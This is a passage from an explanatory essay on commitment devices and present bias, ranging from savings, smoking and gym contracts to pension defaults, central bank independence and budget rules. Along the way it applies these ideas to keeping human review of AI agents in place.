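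The bank tested people again a year after the offer, with almost no warning and no more money at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, depending on how the researchers treated those they could not test. The contract can't have produced all of that difference. In the largest part of the trial, about 59 of the 315 people tested in the CARES group passed. At the control group's rate, only 43 would have passed, so the offer seems to have led 16 more people to quit, but only 9 of the 59 had signed the contract. Chance may account for the rest, or, as Giné and colleagues suggest, the offer may have made quitting seem more feasible even to smokers who turned it down.

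### Penalties that were too small

The SEED account restricted only withdrawals, so clients could stop depositing without breaking a rule. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested a stricter account with another bank on Mindanao. Clients committed to weekly or fortnightly deposits towards a goal such as school fees or house repairs. If they fell three deposits behind, the bank closed the account, returned their savings and gave a penalty to charity. Clients chose the penalty, with a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos, about a day's wage.

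Of 423 people who received this offer, 114 (27%) opened an account. The offer raised average savings by 429 pesos over about four months. This was almost three times the effect of offering an account with SEED's rules, which John tested on a separate group. Yet 55% of those who opened an account defaulted and paid the penalty.

Bad luck does not explain these defaults well. Emergencies such as illness or flood damage struck about 3% of people a week, which would have caused fewer defaults, spread over the whole period. But 35 of the 63 defaulters never made a second deposit. Since 80% of clients had chosen the smallest penalty the bank allowed, they probably underestimated how large a penalty they needed.

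The insurance manager could make the same mistake. Her β is 0.7, but suppose she expects it to be 0.78. She knows she will face a step with an immediate gain of 8 and a later loss of 10, and she expects to accept it because the loss will count for only 7.8. So she arranges to pay an immediate penalty of 0.3 if she takes the step, which would reduce the gain to 7.7 and, she expects, stop her. On the day, however, the loss counts for only 7, so stopping her would require a penalty of just over 1. She takes the step, pays the 0.3 and ends up 2.3 worse off instead of 2.

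If she had expected a β of 0.85, she would have thought she could refuse the step unaided and would not have set a penalty. People who know a little about their own bias are therefore the most likely to choose a harmful contract. John found some support for this. Among people who showed present bias, those who expected to be more tempted were less likely to open an account, but if they did, they chose higher penalties and were less likely to default. The measure is rough, though, because it combines answers about imaginary restaurant vouchers with choices about money, which often reveal little present bias.

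The contract suited some clients, since two thirds of those who completed their plan signed up for a second round. Failure is common elsewhere. John reviews a study of commercial weight-loss bets in which only 20% of people won, and the average stake was $143. More people succeeded in a trial by Kaur and colleagues, where the stakes were large and people set themselves cautious targets.

### Limits on phone use

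The highest take-up comes from a trial of limits on phone apps. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Participants installed software that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set a daily limit for each app. New limits took effect the next day, so participants chose them in advance, and in most cases they could not immediately override them.

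Limits were optional, but 78% of this group set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less than the control group, a drop of 16%. On average, its members would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, or about 55 cents for each hour of use it prevented.

A second experiment within the trial measured habit. The researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during that time. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that.

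Allcott and colleagues combined the two results to estimate how much social media use comes from self-control problems. The limits directly reduced use by 22 minutes a day. Using the apps less today also weakens the desire to use them tomorrow, so the effect would grow over time. In their model, people without self-control problems would eventually spend 48 fewer minutes a day on the apps, a 31% reduction. This estimate could be too low because it assumes that the limits removed self-control problems completely. It also extrapolates from a three-month experiment to a permanent change.

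People varied widely around that average. In a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They warn that their surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and that the limit feature alone would probably have achieved less. Apps have also changed since 2020, particularly with the spread of short videos.

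If relying on AI is habit-forming in the same way, a mild present bias could eventually cause much more reliance than its daily effect suggests. A temporary limit could also keep reducing AI use after it ends. Similarly, in Huang and Vishnoi's model of skill loss, a person who practises unaided for long enough can move from a path that leads to dependence to one that leads to skill.

### Why so few people pay to bind themselves

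Laibson (2015) observes in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* that commitment devices are not a large business, though they should be if present bias is common. In experiments, usually only a minority bind themselves, and people rarely pay much to do so. In *Working over Time*, for example, commitment was popular when it was free but not when it had a price. Frank Schilbach's trial on heavy daytime drinking in India is a partial exception, because 49% of participants chose payments that depended on staying sober when this choice was free, and 32% still did when it reduced what they could earn.

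Part of the answer is that the devices are worth less than one might think, even to people who know their own bias. The insurance manager, with her β of 0.7, would pay at most 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 today to block a future step that gains 8 and loses 10. If she expected her β to be 0.8 or more, she would pay nothing, since she would expect to refuse the step anyway. Participants in the effort experiment by Cerrone and colleagues expected a β of at least 0.8 on average.

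Now suppose there is some chance that she will really need the step, for example because half of her team is ill. The gain would then be 18, and a block would cost her 8. If the chance of this is one in ten, the most she would pay for the block falls by half:

0.7 × (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8) = 0.7

If the chance is one in five, the block is worth nothing to her. An escape clause could restore most of its value. A block that opened only when half the team was ill would be worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12, provided someone else could verify the illness.

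Laibson reaches a similar result for a job that a person keeps putting off. The job takes an hour, and the effort is equivalent to losing between $0 and $40, depending on how busy the person is that day. Each day of delay costs $5. The person has a β of 0.7, knows it, and can commit in advance to doing the job on the first day. By his equations, someone who commits loses $20 on average, while someone who stays flexible loses about $16, because they can wait for a convenient day. A person with no present bias would lose $15. Procrastination therefore costs the flexible person only about $1, while committing to the first day would cost them about $4 more than staying flexible.

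Before setup costs, commitment becomes worthwhile when the cost of the effort varies less from day to day. If the effort always costs between $15 and $25, staying flexible costs about $23 and committing still costs $20. But a future saving of $3 feels like about $2 now, and Laibson puts the money and trouble of setting up a commitment at roughly $5. Someone who expected a β of 0.85 would see even less reason to commit, since they would expect to save less than $1.

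He concludes that free or nearly free devices may still attract users. The phone limits fit this conclusion, because they took little effort to set and anyone who regretted a limit could change it for the next day. But his example involves a single unpleasant job, and he leaves open whether commitment is more valuable in other settings. Someone who faces the same temptation every day, and knows fairly well what the consequences of giving in will be, has more to gain from one decision to block it.

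### People who sign up by mistake

Even the modest demand in these trials may exaggerate how many people want to bind themselves. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they went to the gym at least a set number of times in the next four weeks. The second option could never pay more, so its only attraction was the incentive to exercise. Yet 64% chose it when the target was 8 visits, 49% when it was 12 and 32% when it was 16.

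The researchers then offered gym members the reverse contract, which paid $80 only if they went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted, although few can have wanted to lose money for exercising. Carrera and colleagues report in the later version of their study that about half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often. These people can't all have been fighting temptation. Some probably misjudged what the contracts were worth, and others may just like to say yes.

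When few people want a commitment contract, random errors can make demand look much higher than it is. If only 5% of people want a contract and everyone picks the wrong option 10% of the time, 14% will sign, about two thirds of them by mistake. Some sign-ups in John's trial may also have been mistakes. Of the 159 people who signed up for the account with regular deposits, 45 failed to make the opening deposit when the bank came to collect it a week later.

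Carrera and colleagues showed some gym members their past attendance and told them that members tended to overestimate how often they would go. This made them less likely to choose the contracts for more visits. People who expect to miss the target also expect to lose the $80. As in John's trial, signing a contract with a penalty can therefore be a sign of overconfidence. Ashraf and colleagues' result for women suggests the opposite, but the SEED account had no penalty.

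The contract for 12 visits increased attendance by about 3.5 visits over the four weeks, but people who chose the contracts ended up worse off by an estimated average of $8 to $19, depending on the target. Some missed the target and lost the money, while others put off exercising and then went too often at the end to reach it. The dollar estimates come from a model in which participants had a β of 0.55 but expected it to be 0.84, so they are less certain than the attendance figures.

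Allcott and colleagues argue that such mistakes matter less in their trial because participants kept adjusting their phone limits for 12 weeks instead of making one unfamiliar choice. Participants who used the limits more also reported more signs of addiction and a stronger wish to cut down, whereas Carrera's team found almost no link between choosing a gym contract and measures of present bias. Demand for phone limits is therefore better evidence of present bias than demand for gym contracts.

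### What makes a device work

A penalty has to outweigh the temptation people will feel on the day, and they tend to set it too low. The CARES smokers who passed the six-month test had staked an average of about 1,080 pesos, compared with 277 for those who failed. The larger stake may have helped them quit, but more determined smokers may also have deposited more. Blocking an option altogether, as the phone limits did, means no one has to guess the right penalty, but it makes a mistaken commitment harder to escape.

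The device also has to act on the choice that present bias distorts. The SEED account stopped people from spending their savings, but many clients had trouble making deposits. John's account addressed that problem and raised average savings far more. Automatic enrolment in a pension goes further, since deposits continue unless the saver stops them.

Someone else usually has to enforce the commitment. In CARES, a bank employee collected deposits each week from most clients, and 12% of smokers signed up for this version, compared with 4% for the version without collection. The two versions were partly offered in different towns, so the visits may not explain the whole difference. CARES and John's trial both gave the penalties to charity. John did so because many local people distrusted banks and might not have seen an account that paid penalties to the bank as a way to help themselves.

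A commitment can be enforced only if its trigger leaves no room for argument. A nicotine test, a third missed deposit and a count of minutes all qualify, as does an escape clause that requires a hospital bill. A block on full chatbot solutions during Tuesday's session also qualifies, but a student's resolution not to rely too much on the chatbot is too vague.

Self-knowledge is the hardest condition to meet, and information only partly improves it. In the gym trial, information lowered the β that people expected from 0.86 to 0.78, but their actual β was about 0.55. According to *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, naive people can still get useful restrictions if they join organisations whose members have done well in the past.

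These findings change how researchers should interpret experiments that let developers lock themselves out of automatic review, or students out of full solutions. People who refuse to pay for the lock may know their own bias but fear needing what it blocks. If many people accept a free lock, some may have done so by mistake. Researchers could estimate how many by also offering the opposite lock, which would force developers to use automatic review or students to take full solutions. They could also let people renew the lock each week, since someone who keeps renewing it after experiencing it probably understands it.

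## Default enrolment in retirement saving

Few people sign up for commitment devices, but a default also affects people who never make a decision. The best-studied example is automatic enrolment in workplace retirement plans. Many American employees can put part of their pay into a 401(k), a retirement account offered through their employer, which often adds a matching contribution. Traditionally, they had to fill in a form to join. Under automatic enrolment, the employer enrols new employees unless they opt out, and they can later change their contributions or stop them.

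In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan by default. Of the employees hired afterwards, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before. Many of the new participants also kept the company's default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that few earlier employees had picked.

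Berk, Choi and colleagues (2024) found similar results in a randomised experiment with 7,404 employees at two British firms that offered short-term savings accounts funded from pay. After nine months, participation was 48 percentage points higher among employees who had to opt out than among those who had to opt in, but their average balance was only £114 higher.

### Save More Tomorrow

Many people who save too little know it. Among employees described in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024), 68% felt they saved too little and 24% planned to save more, but only 3% did.

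In *Save More Tomorrow*, Thaler and Benartzi (2004) tested a plan in which employees agreed in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their retirement account and could leave whenever they liked. The first company to try the plan offered it to employees who had just turned down advice to save more immediately. Of these employees, 78% joined, and 80% of those who joined were still in the plan after the fourth pay rise. Their average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay in 40 months. Present bias predicts that people will refuse a sacrifice now but agree to make it later, as these employees did.

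Suppose that saving more means giving up spending worth 100 units of satisfaction each month, and that each month's saving will be worth 120 units in retirement. With a present-bias factor β of 0.7, an employee asked to start today compares 100 with 0.7 × 120 = 84 and refuses. If asked to start next year, the same employee loses nothing from this month's pay, so they compare 0.7 × 100 = 70 with 84 and agree.

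When the first pay rise comes, the employee would like to skip saving that month, for a gain of 100 − 84 = 16, and resume the month after. But suppose each change to the plan means filling in a form, a nuisance of 10. Leaving now and rejoining next month would be a nuisance of 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 17, more than the gain, so the inertia that used to prevent saving now keeps the employee in the plan. If each form were a nuisance of only 5, the employee would leave.

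The plan may have succeeded for reasons other than present bias. Because the extra saving comes out of pay rises, take-home pay doesn't fall, which also appeals to people who dislike losses. Employees also weren't randomly assigned to the plan, so some of those who joined might have saved more anyway.

### How much of the extra saving lasts

Most early studies measured the effect of automatic saving only among people who stayed with the same employer. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024), which some of the early researchers co-wrote, examines nine American firms that between 2005 and 2011 introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in saving, or both. It compares 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

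Choi and colleagues estimated that the policies raised saving by an average of 2.6 percentage points of income if they extrapolated from the first year, as earlier work might have done. The estimate fell to 0.6 points once they included what happened later. It was also 0.6 points for automatic enrolment alone, and 0.2 points for yearly increases added to existing automatic enrolment.

Part of the effect disappeared because employees without automatic enrolment caught up by joining later and raising their contributions. At one firm, the gap in total contributions fell from 2.3% of pay to 0.6% within a year, although automatically enrolled employees were still more likely to participate. The default seems to have held some people below the rate they would have chosen. Madrian and Shea had warned of this. In a passage that Econlib quotes, they mention simulations in which automatic enrolment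 might reduce total saving after only a few years.

Many employees also rejected the yearly increases. In a larger sample of 21 firms, 43% accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. An earlier study reported about 85% acceptance, but it mostly counted people who had not opted out before the first increase was due. In Save More Tomorrow, about 62% of all employees offered the plan were still in it after four pay rises. The workplaces differed, but people may be more willing to stay in a plan they agreed to than in one someone else set up for them.

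Job changes also reduced retirement savings. Between 43% and 90% of employees left their firm within five years, often before they had earned the right to keep all of the employer's contributions. When people left, 42% of the money in their accounts was paid out as cash. Employers could close accounts with balances under $1,000 and send a cheque without asking, and almost all of that money left the retirement system. For these accounts, the default payout reversed the effect of automatic enrolment. About 35% of the money in accounts of $10,000 to $20,000 was also paid out, but only when employees asked for it. Those requests may reflect present bias, since people under 59½ usually pay a 10% penalty on such withdrawals as well as income tax, though some employees had just lost their income and may have needed the money.

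The sample is small, at nine firms, and the long-run figure assumes that people behave the same way in every later job. Employees in plans run by the investment company Vanguard accept yearly increases more often, about 60% of the time. Using that rate, Choi and colleagues estimate that introducing both policies would raise saving by 1.1 points instead of 0.8, which is still modest.

They also cite a model in which present bias first makes automatic saving effective and then leads people to spend the money when they change jobs. A default can keep people on a plan as long as it takes effort to leave, but it offers little protection once a large immediate reward is available. The locked savings accounts in the Philippines did restrict the later choice to spend the money.

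### The dispute over nudges

Defaults have large effects in many other settings. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. The effect was positive and statistically significant in 46 datasets, not significant in ten, and negative in two.

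Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how options are presented that leaves all of them available. Evidence for nudges in general is more disputed. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 440 results and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data and found an average of 0.04 after allowing for the possibility that studies with disappointing results were never published.

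This correction is less informative about defaults than its title suggests. *How well do nudges work* groups defaults with other nudges that change the structure of a decision. For that group, Maier and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43, and called the evidence undecided. Their estimate for nudges about money was 0.00, which can't hold for automatic enrolment, given the 48-point difference in the British experiment.

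Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticises the near-zero average. The statistical models behind it assume the true effects of nudges are spread symmetrically around their average. An average near zero then implies about as many nudges backfire as succeed, yet 91% of the published estimates are positive. Either researchers left a great many failures unpublished, or most nudges do a little good and a few do a lot, and the data aren't enough to tell which. Even on the models used by Maier and colleagues, the nudges that work have an average effect of 0.26.

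Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their data for publication bias and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing, though they advise caution because the results vary so much. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in studies published in academic journals but by only 1.4 points in 126 trials run by government teams. This gap is another common reason for doubt, but it isn't evidence against defaults because, as Choi and colleagues note, the comparison excluded changes to defaults.

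Defaults therefore strongly affect what people choose at first, but their long-run effect on saving is much smaller.

### Four explanations for default effects

People may keep a default because changing it takes effort, because they read it as advice, because giving it up feels like a loss, or because they keep putting off the change. Only the last explanation depends on present bias.

*A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* compared six ways in which making a choice easier or harder can affect behaviour across many settings, and changes to effort had the largest average effect (0.52 standard deviations). For retirement saving, Choi and colleagues describe a model by Taha Choukhmane that explains, without present bias, why people stay with either default at first. The model relies on a switching cost of $250, frequent job changes and slow-vesting employer contributions.

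Madrian and Shea thought that some employees took the default fund as investment advice. Jachimowicz and colleagues likewise found stronger effects when people saw the default as a recommendation or as the status quo, which they would have to give up. Their example is organ donation, where a form can ask people to tick a box either to become donors or to opt out. For someone already filling in the form, ticking a box takes almost no effort and there is nothing to postpone, so advice or loss aversion is a more likely explanation than present bias.

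Procrastination is most plausible when the change is tedious and can wait. Suppose filling in a pension form is as unpleasant as losing $50. Someone without present bias (β = 1) does it today if joining is worth more than $50 in total. A naive person with a β of 0.7 counts tomorrow's effort as only $35, so they put the form off unless each day of delay costs them more than about $21. They could lose $20 a day for years while always intending to join tomorrow.

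A deadline could show whether employees fail to join because of the effort or because they procrastinate. If they could join only during their first month, the form would be just as tedious, so people who had judged it not worth the effort would still stay out. Procrastinators could no longer put it off indefinitely, and many would join on the last day. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggested limited enrolment periods for this reason in 1999.

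### Why defaults favour automation

Whoever sets a default can influence people who never examine it, and the two may have different interests. For example, an employer that matches contributions pays less if the default contribution rate is low. Anthropic likewise chose for every user who left the settings alone when it made automatic review the default in Claude Code.

A default could preserve human review of an AI system's decisions as easily as remove it, but a default of review is less stable. An automatically enrolled employee keeps saving without doing anything, whereas a person who reviews decisions by default has to do the work every day and gets immediate relief by switching review off.

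Suppose the insurance manager can review a day's claims herself, which takes an effort of 8, or let the AI system decide them and bear a loss of 10 later. Her β is 0.7, so the later loss counts as 7 today. Each day she would like to skip the review just once, for a gain of 8 − 7 = 1, and resume tomorrow. If changing the setting takes an effort of 1, switching the review off today and on again tomorrow counts as 1 + 0.7 = 1.7, which is more than the gain, so she keeps reviewing. If it takes an effort of only 0.5, the two changes count as 0.85 and she switches the review off.

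She then finds the same reason to wait every morning, so she never switches it back on. If automatic decisions had been the default, she would have kept that setting in both cases. In this example, a default of human review lasts only if switching it off takes an effort of more than about 0.6, while a default of automation lasts even if one click would end it.

*The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) found in four experiments that short decision times made people more likely to accept defaults that favoured acting. If that applies to AI, a preselected "approve" button would most influence the reviewers who are in the greatest hurry.

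Keeping human review as the default therefore requires making it somewhat inconvenient to switch off. A delay can do this without making the settings harder to use. If switching off review took effect only the next day, the manager would leave it on, because she gives up review only when the relief is immediate. The delay wouldn't stop someone who thought the review was a waste of time, or who faced a competitor that had dropped it.

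### A Save More Tomorrow plan for AI agents

Teams that give an AI agent more authority could agree on the extra review in advance, as employees in Save More Tomorrow agreed to extra saving. Take a team that maintains a company's website. Its coding agent currently suggests changes, and the team expects to let it do more within a year or two. Before it knows when, the team adopts a schedule like this one:

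| What the agent may do | Staff hours it saves per week | Hours of human review per week |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest changes that people make themselves | 5 | 1 |
| Change a test copy of the website | 20 | 5 |
| Change the live website | 40 | 12 |

Agreeing to the schedule adds no work today. Each increase in review also comes out of newly saved time, much as the extra retirement saving came out of pay rises. When the agent gains access to the live website, the team saves another 20 hours and spends 7 of them on review, so nobody has less free time than before.

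The person who grants the new permission would have to book the review hours in the same step, so that review time increased by default. The team could cancel the hours, but only with four weeks' notice, because a present-biased team would be tempted to drop them for immediate relief.

Experience with retirement saving also suggests tying the schedule of review hours to the agent's authority rather than to a particular product. Employees who changed jobs went back to the lowest saving rate, and Choi and colleagues propose letting people carry a higher rate into their next job. Similarly, a team that replaces its agent should keep review hours matched to the new agent's permissions.

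Booking an hour for review does not guarantee that reviewers will read carefully. The team could slip a few deliberately faulty changes into the sample and count how many the reviewers caught. It would also have to watch for the agent gaining authority informally, for example when a tired colleague starts copying its suggestions onto the live website without reading them.

An experiment could show whether present bias makes such a plan attractive. Researchers would ask some teams to add four hours of review this week, others to add them in two months, and a third group to add them when the agent next gained authority. If present bias is the cause, many more teams should accept the two-month delay than the immediate start. If only the third group accepted, because the hours came out of newly saved time, a dislike of losing free time would be the better explanation.

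## Independent central banks and budget rules

A saver who locks up money can rely on a bank to refuse withdrawals, but a state has nobody above it to enforce its decisions, and a later parliament can usually repeal what an earlier one enacted. Many states have still tried to bind later governments through precommitment institutions, which are rules or bodies that make it harder to depart from an earlier decision. Independent central banks have worked fairly well, while rules that limit government borrowing have a mixed record.

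### The temptation to create inflation

A central bank influences inflation mainly by setting short-term interest rates. Lower rates encourage spending, which pushes up prices. If workers have already agreed their wages for the year and prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper for employers, who hire more people. A government therefore has a reason to promise low inflation and to break the promise once wages are set.

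Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this temptation leaves everyone worse off even if the government wants only what is best for the public. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the problem into a simple formula. If π is this year's inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected, the loss to society is

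(a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

The first part is the harm from inflation, which grows faster the higher inflation gets. The second is the benefit of surprising people, such as lower unemployment. Suppose a is 1, b is 4 and inflation is in per cent:

| People expect | Government delivers | Harm from inflation | Benefit of surprise | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | 4% | 8 | 16 | +8 |
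| 4% | 4% | 8 | 0 | −8 |
| 4% | 0% | 0 | −16 | −16 |

If people expect no inflation, the government does best by creating 4% inflation. Workers foresee this and ask for wages to match. Keeping inflation at zero would then put people out of work, so the government creates the 4%. The country ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs, a payoff of −8 instead of the 0 it could have had.

This is a preference reversal without present bias. The government in the example takes full account of the future, and Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem is "not due to myopia". The government changes its mind because other people have acted on their expectations in the meantime.

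In Kydland and Prescott's second example, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, and says it will not build dams to protect them. People expect it to give in once the houses are there, so they build them, and the government then builds the dams. AI laws could be postponed for a similar reason. Companies that expect a delay have little reason to prepare, and when the starting date comes, their lack of preparation is a good argument for delay.

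### Reputation and delegation

Concern for its reputation might keep a government honest. In Barro and Gordon's model, people who have been surprised expect the worst for one year and then trust the government again. Breaking a promise of zero inflation gains 8 now and loses 8 next year, so a government that discounts next year at all will break it. It can keep a less ambitious promise. If next year counts for q times as much as this year, the lowest inflation rate the government will stick to is

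4(1 − q)/(1 + q)

With q at 0.95, the lowest rate a government will stick to is about 0.1%. Present bias makes reputation less effective. A government with a β of 0.7 gives next year a weight of 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665, so that lowest rate rises to 0.8%.

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example, suppose the banker's a is 4 instead of 1. The banker then chooses inflation of b/a = 1%, and workers, who know the banker's preferences, expect 1%. The loss, measured by the public's preferences, falls from 8 to 0.5.

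The drawback is that a banker who cares only about inflation will do too little for employment when an unexpected shock, such as a jump in oil prices, puts jobs at risk. Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight. Lars Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* later showed that the right inflation target can do better, because it removes the excess inflation without distorting the response to shocks. In the example, a bank told to aim for −4% would give in to the temptation to inflate, overshoot by four points and end up at zero. Real central banks also work towards a published target, but it is the rate they actually want, often 2%.

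A legislature that creates an independent central bank can also abolish it. In a 1986 paper, *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff argues that independence still helps as long as revoking it takes time. If surprise inflation helps only in the short run, a delay of a year or two removes most of the temptation. He takes seriously the objection that a central bank is a "mere veil" because the government would overrule it in any real disagreement. He answers that the legislature would itself be divided. Unexpected inflation helps borrowers and hurts lenders, so somebody will usually want to delay a change in the law.

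### Whether independence lowers inflation

Countries with more independent central banks have tended to have lower inflation. In *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline*, Jung, Romelli and Farvaque examined 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and found that reforms increasing legal independence made monetary policy more disciplined and more credible. Romelli (2025) reports that larger reforms took ten years to have their full effect on discipline, and that reforms achieved more in countries that had not reversed earlier ones. The effect on credibility was modest, with an average reform raising it by 6% after ten years, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026), which describes European Central Bank (ECB) research that measured credibility by how close inflation came to its target. *Long Run Inflation* found much larger effects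 on inflation in the long run than in the short run, especially in developing countries.

It is hard to show that independence causes low inflation. A country whose voters hate inflation may both protect its central bank and elect governments that keep prices stable. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, point out that legal independence rarely changes within a country, so most studies have had to compare countries that also differ in culture, politics and economic conditions. Governments can also pressure the bank informally without changing the law.

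One study examined 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. It used news reports to judge which changes were politically motivated, for example because the government had forced out the old governor or appointed an ally. After a politically motivated change was announced, short-term interest rates fell and inflation rose. Economic growth also rose, which is the kind of immediate reward that would tempt a present-biased government. When the new governor held unorthodox views, people's long-term inflation expectations rose by 0.5 to 1 percentage point within two years.

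This is better evidence than a comparison of laws, although a government that replaces its central bank governor may also be planning other policies that raise inflation. Bolhuis and colleagues allowed for earlier economic trends but could not rule out all such plans. They also found that long-term inflation expectations exceeded the official target by about one percentage point in countries where most changes of governor were political. Legal independence was not related to expectations in this way, so whether a government leaves the bank alone in practice may matter more than the text of the law.

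### Pressure on central banks in 2025 and 2026

Central banks have continued to gain legal independence. *Central bank independence* (Eijffinger and de Haan, 2026) cites a count of 35 legal reforms after 2016 that increased it and seven that reduced it. But Jung and colleagues report that about 10% of central banks face political pressure in an average year, including legally independent ones.

The most prominent recent target is the US Federal Reserve. President Trump wanted much lower interest rates, and in August 2025 he tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its seven governors, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The Justice Department later opened a criminal investigation of the chair, Jerome Powell, and closed it in late April 2026, shortly before his term as chair ended. On 29 June the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Cook could stay in office while she challenged her dismissal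 (Sherman, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*, 2026). The court added that Trump could try again if he gave her proper notice and a chance to respond. In October he set up a committee to investigate her and scheduled a hearing at the White House for 5 November (PBS News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026).

Before the June ruling, the Federal Reserve had not cut its main interest rate in 2026, and some of its policymakers were talking about raising it. The legal protection therefore seems to have worked, though only by a single vote in the Supreme Court.

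Elsewhere, the war in Iran raised oil prices and led central banks to increase interest rates or delay cuts, and politicians objected, according to Reuters' *Inflation fight again putting central bank independence under strain, policymakers say*. A rule is easy to respect when following it requires little sacrifice, so the calm years before 2021 were a weaker test of central banks' independence than the years since. In the speech *The quiet erosion of central bank independence*, Schnabel (2026), a member of the ECB's executive board, warned that political attacks could do lasting damage by making people doubt that a bank can ignore politics. In the example, that doubt alone raises expected inflation (πᵉ), and the bank then has to choose between inflation and unemployment.

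### How Congress missed its deficit targets

Budgets present a similar temptation, because spending more or taxing less pleases voters now, while the debt falls partly on later governments. In December 1985 the US Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set falling limits for the federal deficit and required a balanced budget by 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded the limit, automatic cuts would apply to most programmes, with half coming from defence. The cuts were meant to be so unpleasant that Congress and the president would agree on a better way to reduce the deficit.

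They missed every target:

| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 ($ billion) | Target after 1987 revision ($ billion) | Actual deficit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

The law compared each target with a deficit forecast made around the beginning of the fiscal year and required nothing if the deficit later turned out larger. The government could therefore comply by using optimistic forecasts and accounting tricks, such as moving a military payday into a different fiscal year. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that the official assigned to trigger the cuts could not do so, because Congress had the power to remove him. The 1987 revision gave the job to the president's own budget office, which had an interest in a favourable forecast.

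The penalty was also too large to be believable. By the summer of 1990, meeting the target for 1991 would have required automatic cuts of more than $80 billion while the economy was weakening, so Congress and President George H. W. Bush replaced the targets. People in the commitment experiments failed because they chose penalties that were too small, but a very large penalty can also fail, because the legislators who will be blamed for it can repeal it.

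The replacement, the Budget Enforcement Act of 1990, limited the decisions Congress made. It capped the spending Congress approves each year and required legislators to offset new tax cuts and benefits. A recession raises the deficit whatever Congress does, but it doesn't break a spending cap. The new rules held up better, and the budget was in surplus from 1998 to 2001, though strong growth in tax revenue helped greatly. The surplus then removed the reason for restraint. Congress could exceed the caps in an emergency, and for 2000 it used that exception to pay for the census, which the Constitution has required every ten years since 1790. Rogoff had warned in 1986 that governments would abuse vaguely worded exceptions.

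### Germany's debt brake

In 2009 Germany put a debt brake in its constitution, which only a two-thirds majority in both chambers of parliament can change. Since 2016 the brake has limited the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35% of GDP. The structural deficit leaves out the effects of booms and recessions, so the government can borrow more in a downturn. An escape clause allows extra borrowing in natural disasters and other emergencies outside the state's control if parliament votes for it and adopts a repayment plan.

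Unlike the American targets, the brake had an enforcer with no stake in the budget. In November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court stopped the government from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. The dispute over how to fill the gap helped break up the governing coalition a year later.

German public debt fell from about 80% of GDP in 2010 to about 60% in 2019, partly because of the debt brake and partly because of low interest rates and steady growth. Critics blame the brake for neglected bridges and railways, since a government that can't borrow can still save money now by postponing repairs. Rogoff made a similar point about inflation, arguing that a rule that blocks one harmful source of revenue increases the temptation to use others.

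In March 2025 Germany's parliament loosened the debt brake. It exempted most defence spending above 1% of GDP, allowed the federal states to borrow a little, and created a separate €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate protection. The Christian Democrats under Friedrich Merz had campaigned on keeping the brake, but agreed to the change less than two weeks after winning the election on 23 February.

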